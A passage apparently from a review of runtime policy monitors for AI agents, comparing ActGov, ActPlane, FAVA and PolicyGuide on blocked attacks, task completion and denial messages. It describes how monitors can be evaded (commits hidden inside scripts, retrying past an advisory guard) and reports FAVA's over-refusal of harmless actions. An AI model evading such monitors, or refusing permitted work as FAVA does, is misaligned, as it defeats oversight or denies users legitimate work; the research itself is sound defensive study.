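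Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov's fixed rules on a different benchmark from the one used to develop them. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for that benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent should write the detailed rules itself, because it has already read the project and the request. In a JavaScript project, for instance, it could turn "run tests before committing" into a rule like this:

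```
rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run npm test, then commit again."
```

ActPlane enforces a rule that blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the last code change. Because it enforces the rule in the operating system, it also catches a commit made inside a script, which a monitor that only reads tool calls can miss.

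An agent controlled by an attacker would write useless rules, so ActPlane has two levels of rules. A user or company loads its own rules before the agent starts. The agent can then add restrictions for itself and its helpers, but it can't remove or weaken the rules it started with. This is attenuation applied to policies, so an attacker can at worst leave the agent with only the original rules.

This seems the best answer to the disagreement so far, but it works only if the original rules are broad enough for the task, because the agent can't add permissions to them. FAVA instead has a model extract permissions from the task's text and a solver check them against a fixed policy. It blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked. But in the two benchmarks with ordinary task descriptions, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions, because it refuses whenever the task seems sensitive or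 ambiguous. On one of those benchmarks, it scored no better overall than a filter that blocked everything.

### What a refusal should tell an agent

Strict rules do less harm if the agent can recover from a refusal. ActPlane's test compared two versions of the same monitor, one that gave a bare refusal and one that also explained the rule and how to comply. After each refusal, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B had up to five more steps. The agent complied after 86 of 88 detected violations (97.7%) with explanations, and after 27 of 86 (31.4%) with bare refusals. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers agreed with it in every case they reviewed.

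Explaining refusals does harm when the rule itself is wrong. Of the 76 runs that had obeyed the original instructions, 18 went wrong when refusals were explained and only one when they were not, probably because an agent follows a clear but mistaken explanation and gives up a legitimate action.

A useful denial message names the rule, the missing condition and a step that would satisfy it. Becker and Nanz's abduction could compute the missing condition for a monotonic policy. The monitor should also be able to observe the step, as ActPlane does when it checks that the tests passed. If the message only asks the agent to confirm that it has permission, a manipulated agent will confirm it. When no step would make the call acceptable, such as when the agent tries to send secret plans to a stranger, the message should tell the agent to stop trying or ask the user. It should not explain why the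 plans are secret, because that would only help an attacker who is steering the agent.

In long procedures, advice given only when an action is refused can come too late. PolicyGuide turns a company's policy into a graph of steps, and a second model tells the agent which step comes next before each reply to the customer. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 without help succeeded in all four attempts on 19% of tasks. A guard that checked only calls that would change data raised this to 20%, and PolicyGuide raised it to 61%. On the retail tasks, where few steps have a fixed order, PolicyGuide made almost no difference (61% instead of 60%). Kang and colleagues designed it as an advisor rather than a strict barrier. It blocks the first unauthorized change after a customer's message, but if the agent ignores the advice and immediately tries again, the change goes through.
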